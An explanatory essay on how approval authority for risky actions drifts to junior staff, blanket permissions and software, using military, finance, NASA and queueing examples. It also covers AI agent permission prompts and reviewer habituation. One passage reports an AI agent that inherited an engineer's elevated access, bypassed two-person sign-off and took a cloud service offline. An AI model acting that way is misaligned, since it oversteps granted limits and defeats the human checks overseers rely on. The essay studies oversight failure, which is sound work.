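# Why approval authority for consequential automated actions drifts downward over time

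## What does it mean for approval authority to drift downward?

Approval authority is the right to decide whether an action may go ahead. When the action is dangerous or costly, organisations usually start by reserving that right for senior people. Over the following years it tends to move to more junior people, blanket permissions or software. In 2015 nearly every American air strike in Iraq and Syria that put civilians at risk needed formal approval from a four-star commander in Florida, Military Times reported. By February 2017 American advisers working alongside Iraqi brigades could call in strikes directly, according to Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017).

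*Delegation* is an explicit grant of approval authority to a lower level, another body or a machine. An *approval threshold* is the level of risk, cost or expected harm above which staff must ask a higher approver. A *standing permission* is one approval that covers a whole class of future actions. *Drift* is a lasting loosening of approval that builds through many small changes, whether or not anyone chose the end result. Drift often includes delegations, but it can happen without any, as when the same person keeps the same job but stops reading the requests. Formal authority (the right to decide under the written rules) can then stay in place while real authority (effective control over the decision) moves elsewhere.

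Two military terms also recur. *Rules of engagement* are the orders that state when, against whom and with whose permission soldiers may use force. *Target engagement authority* is the US military's name for the authority to approve a strike on a particular target.

### Why organisations ask for a signature

People who want a purchase or a military strike are rarely the best judges of whether it is wise. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and setting rewards). Approval is the ratification step. The same people usually initiate and implement a decision. Fama and Jensen argued that when those people bear little of the financial cost of their own mistakes, the organisations that survive give ratification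 and monitoring to somebody else.

A second person also brings a second judgement, and Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when that is worth having. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of requests are good and earn $x_1$ each, while the rest are bad and lose $x_2$ each. A reviewer approves a good request with probability $p_1$ and a bad one with a smaller probability $p_2$. If two reviewers must both say yes, good requests pass with probability $p_1^2$ and bad ones with probability $p_2^2$. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, one reviewer lets through 90% of the good requests and 20% of the bad. Two let through 81% and 4%. The second signature pays when the losses it prevents exceed the gains it blocks:

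$$(1-\alpha)\,x_2\,p_2(1-p_2) > \alpha\,x_1\,p_1(1-p_1)$$

Sah and Stiglitz derived this condition by comparing two reviewers who must agree with two who can each approve alone. The condition is the same when the comparison is with a single reviewer. If 95% of requests are good, the numbers above make a second signature worthwhile once a bad request costs about eleven times what a good one earns. It therefore makes sense to require senior sign-off where a rare mistake would be disastrous, but not for small purchases such as stationery. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledged that their model leaves out the time each extra level adds. The model also assumes that the second reviewer checks the requests. If that person approves everything, 20% of the bad requests get through, the same share as with one reviewer.

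Sign-off also establishes who is responsible, so an auditor knows whom to ask. Under the 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal managers, people in key roles can delegate work and authority but remain responsible for what they were assigned.

The last reason is delay, which is useful when nobody can undo the action. Jeff Bezos called such decisions "one-way doors" in a letter to Amazon's shareholders, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), and wanted executives to make them slowly and after consultation. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text, and their makers have built in the same kind of stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global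 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several such products in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A *permission prompt* is an agent's request for a person to approve its next action.

### Five forms of loosening

1. *The approver's rank falls.* A director used to decide, and now a supervisor does.
2. *The threshold rises.* Requests that once went up the hierarchy stay down, because they no longer count as large or risky enough.
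3. *One approval covers more actions.* A standing permission replaces a run of separate requests. A US military spokesman, using strikes on oil trucks as his example, told Military Times what headquarters says once a type of target has come up often enough: "You don't need to show us that anymore." Some coding agents offer the same choice on screen. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for the session or longer, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes.
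4. *Each request gets less examination.* The approver and the rules stay the same and the attention shrinks. At the far end is *reflex approval*, when someone approves without examining the request.
5. *A machine or a default replaces the person.* Software decides, or the action goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. A model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person is an *automated reviewer*.

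Less thorough review is the hardest of these to notice because it leaves no memo or changed setting behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that this can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

All five can happen under a policy that hardly changes. Suppose a company has a one-sentence policy that the finance director or a delegate approves every material payment before it is sent. An appendix defines "material" as above £10,000. In the first year, the director reviews 30 such payments a week, spends ten minutes on each, five hours in all, and sends three back.

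By the fifth year, the company has grown and 400 payments a week exceed £10,000. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 67 hours. The director names an accounts supervisor as delegate, which the policy allows. Someone raises the threshold in the appendix to £25,000, leaving 240 payments a week that need approval. The supervisor begins to approve suppliers instead of invoices, so one approval covers a supplier's bills for a year, and the number falls to 150. A new payment system then arrives with a setting that releases any payment still waiting at noon on Friday, and about 50 a week go out that way. The supervisor has two and a half hours to review the other 100, or 90 seconds each, and sends two back.

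The sentence in the policy has not changed since the first year. The director would once have read all 400 payments for ten minutes each, but now a supervisor reads 100 of them for a minute and a half each. People had a sensible reason for each step that led to this outcome, but nobody chose the outcome itself.

Real organisations show the same gap between rule and practice. In March 2017 General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, told Congress "We have not relaxed the rules of engagement" and, in the same testimony, described command of air power moving "down to the tactical edge" (The Washington Times, 2017). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which nobody had set up with an agent in mind. The agent bypassed the two-person sign-off for production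 changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

### When passing authority down is sound

Loosening can be the right decision. The director's ten minutes may have been too many from the start, and in Sah and Stiglitz's model each extra required signature causes some good requests to be rejected. Delegation is sound when the lower level knows more, when errors do little harm or can be reversed, and when someone checks the results, but a delegation may meet only some of these conditions.

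Fama and Jensen used the term "specific information" for detail that is hard to pass from one person to another. In a complex organisation, people at every level hold some of it. Fama and Jensen concluded that it is efficient to let these people propose and carry out decisions, and to spread out some of the ratifying and monitoring too. For example, an accounts supervisor who talks to suppliers every week may well spot an odd invoice faster than a director would.

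In a later shareholder letter, Amazon classifies decisions by whether they can be reversed. A decision is a "two-way door" if a mistake can be undone with few ramifications, and staff can make such decisions "quickly and locally". The next invoice can correct an overpayment to a regular supplier, but money paid to a fraudster is often gone for good. Reversibility also depends on how often someone checks the work. Wang and colleagues concluded from 695 documented incidents that what a person can see, stop and undo when an AI agent fails depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. An error that was easy to correct while a person watched every step can become hard to undo if the agent finishes the whole job first.

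Fama and Jensen expected delegation to work because someone other than the decision-maker ratifies and monitors decisions. GAO tells managers to delegate only as far as their objectives require and to examine each delegation for segregation of duties, meaning that different people authorise a transaction, hold the assets and keep the accounts.

Delegations that are each sound can still add up to drift. Each step at the invented company might have passed all three tests at the time, but it relied on checks that other steps were removing. Approving a supplier for a year looks safe if somebody studies new suppliers carefully, and releasing whatever is left on Friday looks safe if the supervisor has already dealt with the unusual requests. Neither assumption holds up well when each request gets 90 seconds. By the fifth year, 300 of the 400 payments go out without anyone reading them, and nobody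 samples them afterwards. Anyone checking for drift therefore has to apply the three tests to the total change since the first arrangement, because testing only the latest change will miss most of the drift.

### What would count as evidence of drift

Recording six measures over several years would show most of the drift. The table gives invented figures for the same company, with an innocent explanation for each change.

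| Measure | Year 1 | Year 5 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver's rank | Finance director | Accounts supervisor | The supervisor knows the suppliers better |
| Threshold | £10,000 | £25,000 | Prices and turnover have grown |
| Requests per approver, per week | 30 | 100 | Requests have become simpler |
| Seconds per request | 600 | 90 | Software now does the routine matching |
| Refusal rate | 10% | 2% | Staff have learnt what will pass |
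| Errors caught | 8 of 10 planted false invoices | 3 of 10 | The planted invoices have become harder to spot |

The number of requests each approver receives can fall while approval loosens, because every standing permission removes requests from the queue. The count therefore has to start with all the actions taken, such as 400 payments, and then record how many a person read, such as 100.

Patent offices provide evidence on the effect of giving reviewers less time per request. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the review of AI output, cites research on patent examiners who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since these examiners have just earned a promotion.

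Elapsed time is a much worse measure of attention than time spent reading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. But the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the changes sat longer in a queue and then got less attention. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. However, the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents were updated during those months, so some of the extra approvals may have been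 deserved. The drop in comments is better evidence of habit, though it also fits a reviewer who has correctly learnt that the code has fewer problems.

The refusal rate has a similar problem, as algebra from *Flow-by-Flow* shows. If $V$ items come up for review, a share $p$ of them contain errors and reviewers detect a share $d$ of those errors, then reviewers catch $Vpd$ errors and miss $Vp(1-d)$. The organisation sees the number caught immediately but may never see the number missed. If 5% of requests contain an error, a reviewer who handles 100 requests and detects 80% of the errors catches four and misses one. If the load rises to 1,000 and detection falls to 20%, the reviewer catches ten and misses forty. The refusal rate has dropped from 4% to 1%, which can look as if the requests have improved. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that review is good either. *Just AI Governance and the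 Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes that point about corrections to AI output and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

Errors caught is the most informative of the six and takes the most work to collect. One method is to log every defect with its severity and whether it surfaced during review, after review but before use, or in use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for AI-produced work. Another method is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a version for AI agents in which the tester blocks the false action before it can take effect. The paper also treats an agent as more autonomous than the policy states if its human approvals are a formality.

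Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend planted errors, and suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates hold steady. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer can use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. They also warn that it is open to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on a 10% refusal rate may aim for that rate instead of judging each payment on its merits.

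## Why does a crowded approval queue push decisions to lower levels?

The finance director in the invented company would have needed 67 hours a week to keep reading every payment. Most approvers fall behind well before their total workload exceeds their available hours, because requests tend to arrive in bunches.

### How the wait grows

Take one approver who needs ten minutes for an average request and can therefore handle six an hour. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. The standard formula for a single queue gives the mean wait from filing a request to getting an answer, including the review itself:

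$$W = \frac{1}{6-\lambda}\ \text{hours}$$

With three requests an hour, the wait is 20 minutes. With five it is 60 minutes, and with 5.5 it is 120, so 10% more requests double the wait. At five an hour, the approver is still idle for a sixth of the day. That spare time doesn't help much, because free minutes in a quiet morning can't be used for four requests that arrive together in the afternoon. At six or more an hour, the queue never settles at a steady length.

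Many requests are also worthless if the answer comes late. A supplier's offer expires, or a vehicle that a pilot wanted to strike drives away. If each opportunity lasts half an hour and requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the share that expires before the approver answers is $\exp(-(6-\lambda)/2)$. This share is 22% at three requests an hour, 61% at five and 78% at 5.5.

These figures assume that requests arrive independently and that the approver is always available and takes them in order. They also assume that many reviews are short and a few are very long, and that nobody withdraws a request after it has expired. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean wait at five requests an hour would be 35 minutes instead of 60. Withdrawing expired requests would also shorten the wait, while meetings and sleep would lengthen it. The wait would still rise steeply near full capacity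 in all these cases, but not if requests came by appointment. A fast lane for urgent requests only shifts the delay to other people, without lowering the average wait, unless the approver can tell in advance which reviews will be quick.

### The cheapest way to shorten the queue

The table compares four changes at five requests an hour, assuming that a subordinate or a second senior approver also takes ten minutes per request.

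| Change | Mean wait | Half-hour chances lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 61% |
| The approver cuts the average review to five minutes | 9 minutes | 3% |
| Five subordinates each take a fifth of the requests | 12 minutes | 8% |
| A second senior approver shares the queue | 12 minutes | 8% |
| Staff make one request an hour instead of five | 12 minutes | 8% |

The last three changes work about equally well, so an organisation will tend to choose between them on cost and convenience. A second senior approver is expensive and has to be taken off other work, and the two approvers may judge similar requests differently. Making fewer requests means staff give up four of every five things they wanted to do, and whoever sets their targets has to accept the lower output. The subordinates already work there, each would spend only ten minutes an hour on approvals, and the approver can appoint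 them with a memo.

Shortening reviews is even easier, because the approver can start the same afternoon without asking anyone. It also reduces the wait more than any other change in the table. A standing permission is nearly as simple. If it covers half the requests, those no longer wait and the rest wait 17 minutes.

None of these figures measures how many bad requests get through. The requester can time the wait, but a weaker check is hard to notice. A manager who compares the options only by waiting time will therefore choose quick reviews or junior approvers, even when another senior approver would be worth the money.

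### How a busy approver loses real authority

An approver can lose control of decisions without delegating anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal, who has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate who looks for projects and proposes one. At the start neither knows what any project is worth. Each can put effort into finding out, and each either learns everything or learns nothing. The principal's expected payoff is

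$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

- $E$ is the probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth.
- $B$ is the profit from the project the principal likes best.
- $e$ is the probability that the subordinate learns what the projects are worth.
- $\alpha$ measures how closely their interests agree. The subordinate's favourite project earns the principal $\alpha B$ on average, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
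- $g(E)$ is what the principal's effort costs, in time and in other work left undone.

A principal who has learned the facts picks the best project and earns $B$. Otherwise the principal approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because that earns $\alpha B$ and doing nothing earns zero. The subordinate then has real authority, although the principal could still have refused. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead.

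The principal's best level of effort satisfies $(1-\alpha e)B = g'(E)$. The left side is what the principal gains from knowing the facts rather than relying on the subordinate. The right side is what the principal gives up by making a little more effort. Overload raises the right side because time spent on one request is taken from the others, so $E$ falls.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose $B$ is 100, $\alpha$ is 0.5, the principal's effort costs $70E^2$, and the subordinate works harder when the principal interferes less, so that $e = 0.8(1-E)$. The principal is then informed 60% of the time and the subordinate 32% of the time, and the subordinate's choice accounts for 18% of the projects that go ahead. If the cost of the principal's effort doubles to $140E^2$ while the principal's formal right to decide stays the same, the principal is informed 25% of the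 time and the subordinate 60%. The subordinate's choice then accounts for 64% of the projects that go ahead.

In this example, the principal's payoff falls only from 41 to 39. It would have fallen to 29 if the subordinate had not started to work harder. Aghion and Tirole concluded that overload could help or hurt the principal overall. They found that the best-run firm in their model always gives the boss more subordinates than the boss can properly supervise, because this makes a promise not to interfere believable. They noted that a boss who spent the time on leisure would have the same effect on the staff, but the staff would not believe a promise to do so.

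Urgency has much the same effect as overload. In another version of the model, the principal begins checking only after a proposal arrives, and every day of checking is a day of lost profit. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the principal stops checking and approves. If the principal's interests are close enough to the proposer's, the principal approves without checking.

Overload also means that a principal loses less by handing over the formal right to decide. Formal authority changes the outcome only when the principal and the subordinate both know the facts and want different things. A principal who seldom knows the facts seldom has reason to overrule the subordinate. In the model, a principal should first delegate the decisions that matter little to the principal and those where the subordinate's interests are similar. This would look like a rising approval threshold, with small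 and routine requests delegated first.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that an average proposal is worth more to the principal than doing nothing. That is reasonable for investment projects, but an approver of dangerous actions may face proposals that do more harm than good on average. An approver with no time to check those should refuse them all. Aghion and Tirole discuss a milder case, in which one project would lose the principal money and the subordinate can prove what each project is worth. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not the harmful one. Overload therefore loosens approval when people presume that requests are fine, but it may block every request if they presume harm.

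### Sending only the hard cases up

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate and the boss want different things, but authority can also move down when everybody wants the same thing, because a senior person's time is scarce. Luis Garicano explains this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), which treats a hierarchy as a way to save on learning. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the unusual ones to a manager, who has learned the rest. This is usually called management by exception.

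A simplified version appears in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013), published in *Management Science* in 2014. Each worker can solve a share $F$ of the problems that come up and asks a manager for help with the rest. Each question takes $h$ of the manager's time, so each worker uses $h(1-F)$ of it. Suppose a worker meets 20 problems a day, solves 80% of them, and takes 15 minutes of the manager's time with each of the other four. That adds up to an hour, so a manager with an eight-hour day can support eight workers. If the workers learn to solve 90%, the same manager can support 16.

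The firm should keep teaching its workers until the next lesson costs more than the managers' time it would save. When asking for help costs more, the firm should have workers settle more problems themselves. A long queue has a similar effect because waiting for an answer adds to that cost, although Garicano counted only the manager's time.

The workers in Garicano's model have learned what they need to know before they take on a problem, but a supervisor who inherits a director's backlog may not have. The workers also recognise which problems are beyond them, whereas a supervisor may not recognise a fraudulent invoice, because it is designed to look routine. The difference that matters most for dangerous actions is that the model assigns problems by how common they are and takes no account of how much damage a mistake would do. An action that was once rare enough to go to a senior officer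 can become common without becoming any safer, and under the model it should then go to somebody junior.

### Better information and better communication have opposite effects

If decisions move down because it is hard to consult superiors, then easier communication should move them back up. Bloom and colleagues give the example of ambassadors, who a century ago could decide on matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments. Modern communications have left them with few major decisions. Easier access to information should move decisions down, since it lets junior people handle more by themselves. For example, nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

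Bloom and colleagues tested both predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's authorisation, which is an approval threshold. They also asked who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. The interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored. The researchers then matched the answers with a commercial survey of the technology in each firm.

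The information technology was planning software, which puts a firm's data on orders, inventory, machines and staff into one system. The communication technology was an internal network linking the firm's sites. Plant managers in firms with planning software had about 0.19 of a standard deviation more autonomy than similar managers without it, while those in firms with an internal network had about 0.19 less. Factory workers had more freedom to set their own pace and tasks in firms with design and manufacturing software and less in firms with networks, but the network result was too weak to distinguish from chance.

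The most persuasive part of the evidence is that one kind of technology was associated with more autonomy for plant managers and the other with less. Both should have increased autonomy if technology mattered mainly by making units easier to coordinate, or reduced it if technology mattered mainly by showing head office what the plants were doing.

Firms that had already decentralised might have been keener to buy planning software. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to have the software, for reasons that should have nothing to do with how they share out authority. The software still appeared to raise autonomy. They checked networks in a similar way, using differences between countries in the price of leased lines, and again found that networks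 reduced autonomy. But when they ran the two checks together on a smaller sample, only the software result held up, and only weakly. Bloom and colleagues say both checks had less statistical power than they would have liked.

The effects are also modest. Raising the share of firms with planning software by 20 percentage points would increase average autonomy by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, though Bloom and colleagues call this substantial because it matches the effect of a 38% rise in the share of employees with degrees. The survey measured autonomy only once, so it can show differences between firms but not shifts in authority within them. It also covers investment and hiring, where an average request probably does some good.

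Even so, the results suggest that new technology doesn't always move approval down. A better connection to head office can move it up, as long as somebody there has time to answer. Email speeds up sending a request but does little to speed up reading it. If a fast connection brings 5.5 requests an hour to an approver who used to get three, the mean wait rises from 20 minutes to two hours, which gives people a reason to decide locally again.

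### Why delay usually counts for more than harm

An approver with a long queue gets complaints every day from people who know who is holding them up and can say exactly what they lost. When a hurried approval causes damage, it may take months to appear, and by then several other people have been involved. An approver who prevents a disaster may get no thanks, because nobody can point to a disaster that didn't happen. Repenning and Sterman (2001) made that point in the title of their article on improving how firms work, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

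The earlier queue shows how lopsided this can be. Five requests an hour is 10,000 a year, given 50 working weeks of 40 hours. Suppose that one of those requests would cause a serious accident if it went ahead, and that dangerous requests expire as often as any others. Suppose also that a ten-minute review catches 80% of dangerous requests and a five-minute review catches 50%.

Cutting reviews from ten minutes to five reduces the number of chances that expire each year from about 6,100 to about 300, but it raises the accident rate from one every 13 years to one every two years. The approver sees within days that fewer chances are expiring. But somebody who holds the job for a year has a 62% chance of leaving before the first accident, and will probably remember the shorter reviews as a success.

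On these figures, the shorter reviews are worthwhile only if an accident does less harm than about 14,000 lost chances. It could easily do more if people died. Approvers' daily experience is almost the same in either case, so they can't tell from experience alone whether the shorter reviews are worthwhile.

A backlog can also use up the time an approver needs to follow up on past decisions. *The Capability Trap* (2017) describes organisations that respond to pressure for quick results by working harder and cutting back on maintenance, improvement and learning. Their abilities decline, performance falls, and the pressure grows. The idea comes from research on manufacturing, but an approver who stops this follow-up to clear today's requests is making a similar trade.

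Complaints add to the imbalance where they are the main check on officials. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) argued that officials then have a reason to grant requests they should refuse, to avoid complaints. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit is unlikely to report it.

Prendergast also showed how an organisation may resist this pressure. When the temptation to give in is strong, it can make sense to ignore even legitimate complaints, bias oversight against applicants and take longer over decisions than would otherwise be sensible. An office that looks slow and stubborn may be protecting its approvers from that temptation, so a crowded queue does not always lead to looser approval.

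The argument from delay is also weak when waiting does little harm, as with a request that would be just as useful next month. It can reverse when one visible disaster would end the approver's career while the people kept waiting have nobody to complain to. It fails when harm is frequent, appears quickly and is easy to trace to the approval that allowed it. If one request in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 10,000, the five-minute reviews would let through nearly one accident a week, and the approver would have good reason to return to ten-minute reviews within the month.

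## Why do shortcuts and reflex approvals become normal?

Approvers first take shortcuts because of a backlog, but many of the shortcuts continue after the backlog clears. Three accident researchers offer explanations. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, looked at cost and effort. The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked at how engineers judged evidence, and Scott Snook, a US Army officer, looked at how units that seldom need each other grow apart.

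### Rasmussen: small savings push work towards danger

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within limits set by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Written rules never settle every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations. Staff keep the variations that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both habits move work away from the limits on cost and workload, and therefore towards the limit of safe operation.

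People rarely notice how close the third edge is, because dangerous work usually has several safeguards. If someone skips one, the others still hold and nothing happens. How much one person can safely skip depends on what everybody else has skipped, which that person can't see. Rasmussen concluded that overlapping safeguards are likely to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Eventually an ordinary slip causes an accident, and without that slip, another would probably have caused one later.

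One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the business had added equipment to the ship, carried too many passengers, put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a new route with a different docking procedure. Each was trying to keep its own costs low, and none could see the combined effect of the changes.

A second signature is a safeguard of this kind, because either signer can stop reading with no visible change in the paperwork. Rasmussen thought that operators who broke formal rules were often acting rationally given their workload, rather than being lazy. He pointed out that civil servants can stage a strike simply by following every rule.

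### Vaughan: yesterday's exception becomes today's standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers had been finding eroded O-rings on returning shuttles for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called what happened the *normalisation of deviance*: a group comes to treat as normal something that it first counted as a fault. It works like this:

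1. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They analyse it and conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and managers formally accept the risk.
3. The shuttle flies again and returns safely.
4. When more damage appears, engineers compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design.

Each round can therefore allow slightly worse damage than the last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same pattern behind the loss of a second shuttle and compared this growing record of accepted damage to "an elastic waistband".

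The evidence was also harder to interpret at the time than it looks now. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of misleading signal. Some were mixed: a clean flight would follow a damaged one, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually, damage became so frequent that it seemed to be a sign that the machine was working as expected.

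A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe returns in a row.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, and all the responsible parties had to sign. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this requirement had in effect left no one accountable. Senior managers relied on the project engineers for the analysis, and presentations became shorter as they moved up the levels. The top level kept formal authority, but real authority stayed with the people who had defined the risk, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest.

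Past approvals also changed what a doubter had to prove. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but this time managers wanted proof that it was unsafe. The engineers lacked the data because nobody had considered the problem urgent enough to collect them. Thiokol's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation.

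Most of this happened within the rules. Vaughan had expected to find violations, but the cases she examined were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

### Snook: each unit adapts without telling the others

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the accident partly to *practical drift*, which Princeton University Press, his publisher, quotes him as defining as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, sets out his four stages:

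1. Planners write detailed rules for the worst case, in which many units depend closely on one another.
2. Units follow the rules and find that ordinary days rarely call for all of them.
3. Each unit drops or changes the steps it doesn't need. This works well, because the units seldom depend on one another, and the new habits become automatic.
4. A rare situation arises in which they do depend on one another. Each unit acts as if the others were still following the written rules, although it has stopped following them itself.

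After the accident, planners usually add more rules, and the cycle begins again.

Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several such adaptations in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters visited a town just inside the zone so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. Controllers on the radar plane were supposed to hand each aircraft over to a colleague when it entered the zone. They had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border. On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

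The rules of engagement also required the lead F-15 pilot to report an unidentified aircraft to a command officer on the radar plane and wait for permission to fire, but he did neither. The officer expected pilots to ask, while some pilots believed they could decide for themselves when a threat was imminent. The operation's commander thought coordination was working, partly because he flew with an F-16 squadron that received the helicopters' schedules. That squadron's leader had gone out of his way to get them, and the F-15 squadron had no such arrangement.

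Leveson and colleagues say controllers routinely skipped the handover for helicopters, even when they sat side by side. They disagree on this point with Snook, who blamed the missed handover on a broken computer terminal that had separated two controllers who usually sat together.

### How the three explanations differ

In the finance office from the earlier example, an auditor using Rasmussen's explanation would look at the review time, which shrinks because everyone gains a little from shorter reviews. An auditor using Vaughan's would look at the approval threshold. After a good year at £25,000, somebody proposes £30,000 and calls it a small rise, because nobody remembers that the limit began at £10,000. An auditor using Snook's would look at the gap between departments, where the supervisor assumes that purchasing has checked each new supplier and purchasing assumes that the supervisor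 reads the invoices.

An auditor who looks only for broken rules would catch some of the drift Snook describes but could completely miss the drift Vaughan describes. At NASA, the exceptions went through official reviews, and the records of those reviews helped people feel safe. Over Iraq, some of the most important changes had never been added to the written procedures.

### Being right 99.9% of the time by refusing nothing

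In all three explanations, an approver remains in place but has less and less reason to look closely. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, an approver who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A careful colleague who catches 80% of the dangerous requests but wrongly refuses 2% of the safe ones is right only about 98% of the time, because they wrongly refuse about 20 of every 1,000 requests.

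Careful review makes about twenty times as many mistakes as reflex approval. Leaving aside the time it takes, it is still the better policy if approving a dangerous request does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one. A strike on the wrong target easily meets that condition, but approvers won't see this in their daily work.

At 100 requests a week, the careful approver wrongly refuses two, and the people affected can complain the same day. The approver who accepts everything lets through a dangerous request about every ten weeks. If later safeguards stop four out of five of those, visible harm occurs on average once in a 50-week working year, and a given year has a 37% chance of passing without any. Rasmussen's overlapping safeguards protect the organisation, but they also hide the approver's mistakes.

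### People miss what they rarely see

Even an approver who wants to catch dangerous requests may miss one because they are so rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in simulated airport baggage screening, varying how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

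The main reason seems to be that people change how they decide, while their ability to tell a target from its surroundings stays much the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model with two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, which rises when targets are rare. The other is how long the person searches before giving up. Eye-tracking studies fit this model. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

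Experience doesn't remove the problem. Researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and real screening can involve much rarer targets than most experiments do. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

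Some obvious remedies also failed in the laboratory. Wolfe's group tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also produced more false alarms. The failure of paired searching suggests that a second signature may not fix inattention, although two people who search separately might do better.

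More feedback can make things worse. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they heard after each answer whether it was correct. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as targets.

This complicates the account of the approver who gets almost no corrective feedback. Getting no feedback at all might be less harmful than getting steady confirmation, and most approvers probably get something closer to confirmation, since they can see that the approved payment went out and nobody complained. Searching an image differs enough from judging a request that this is only a guess.

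### Relying on the machine and losing practice

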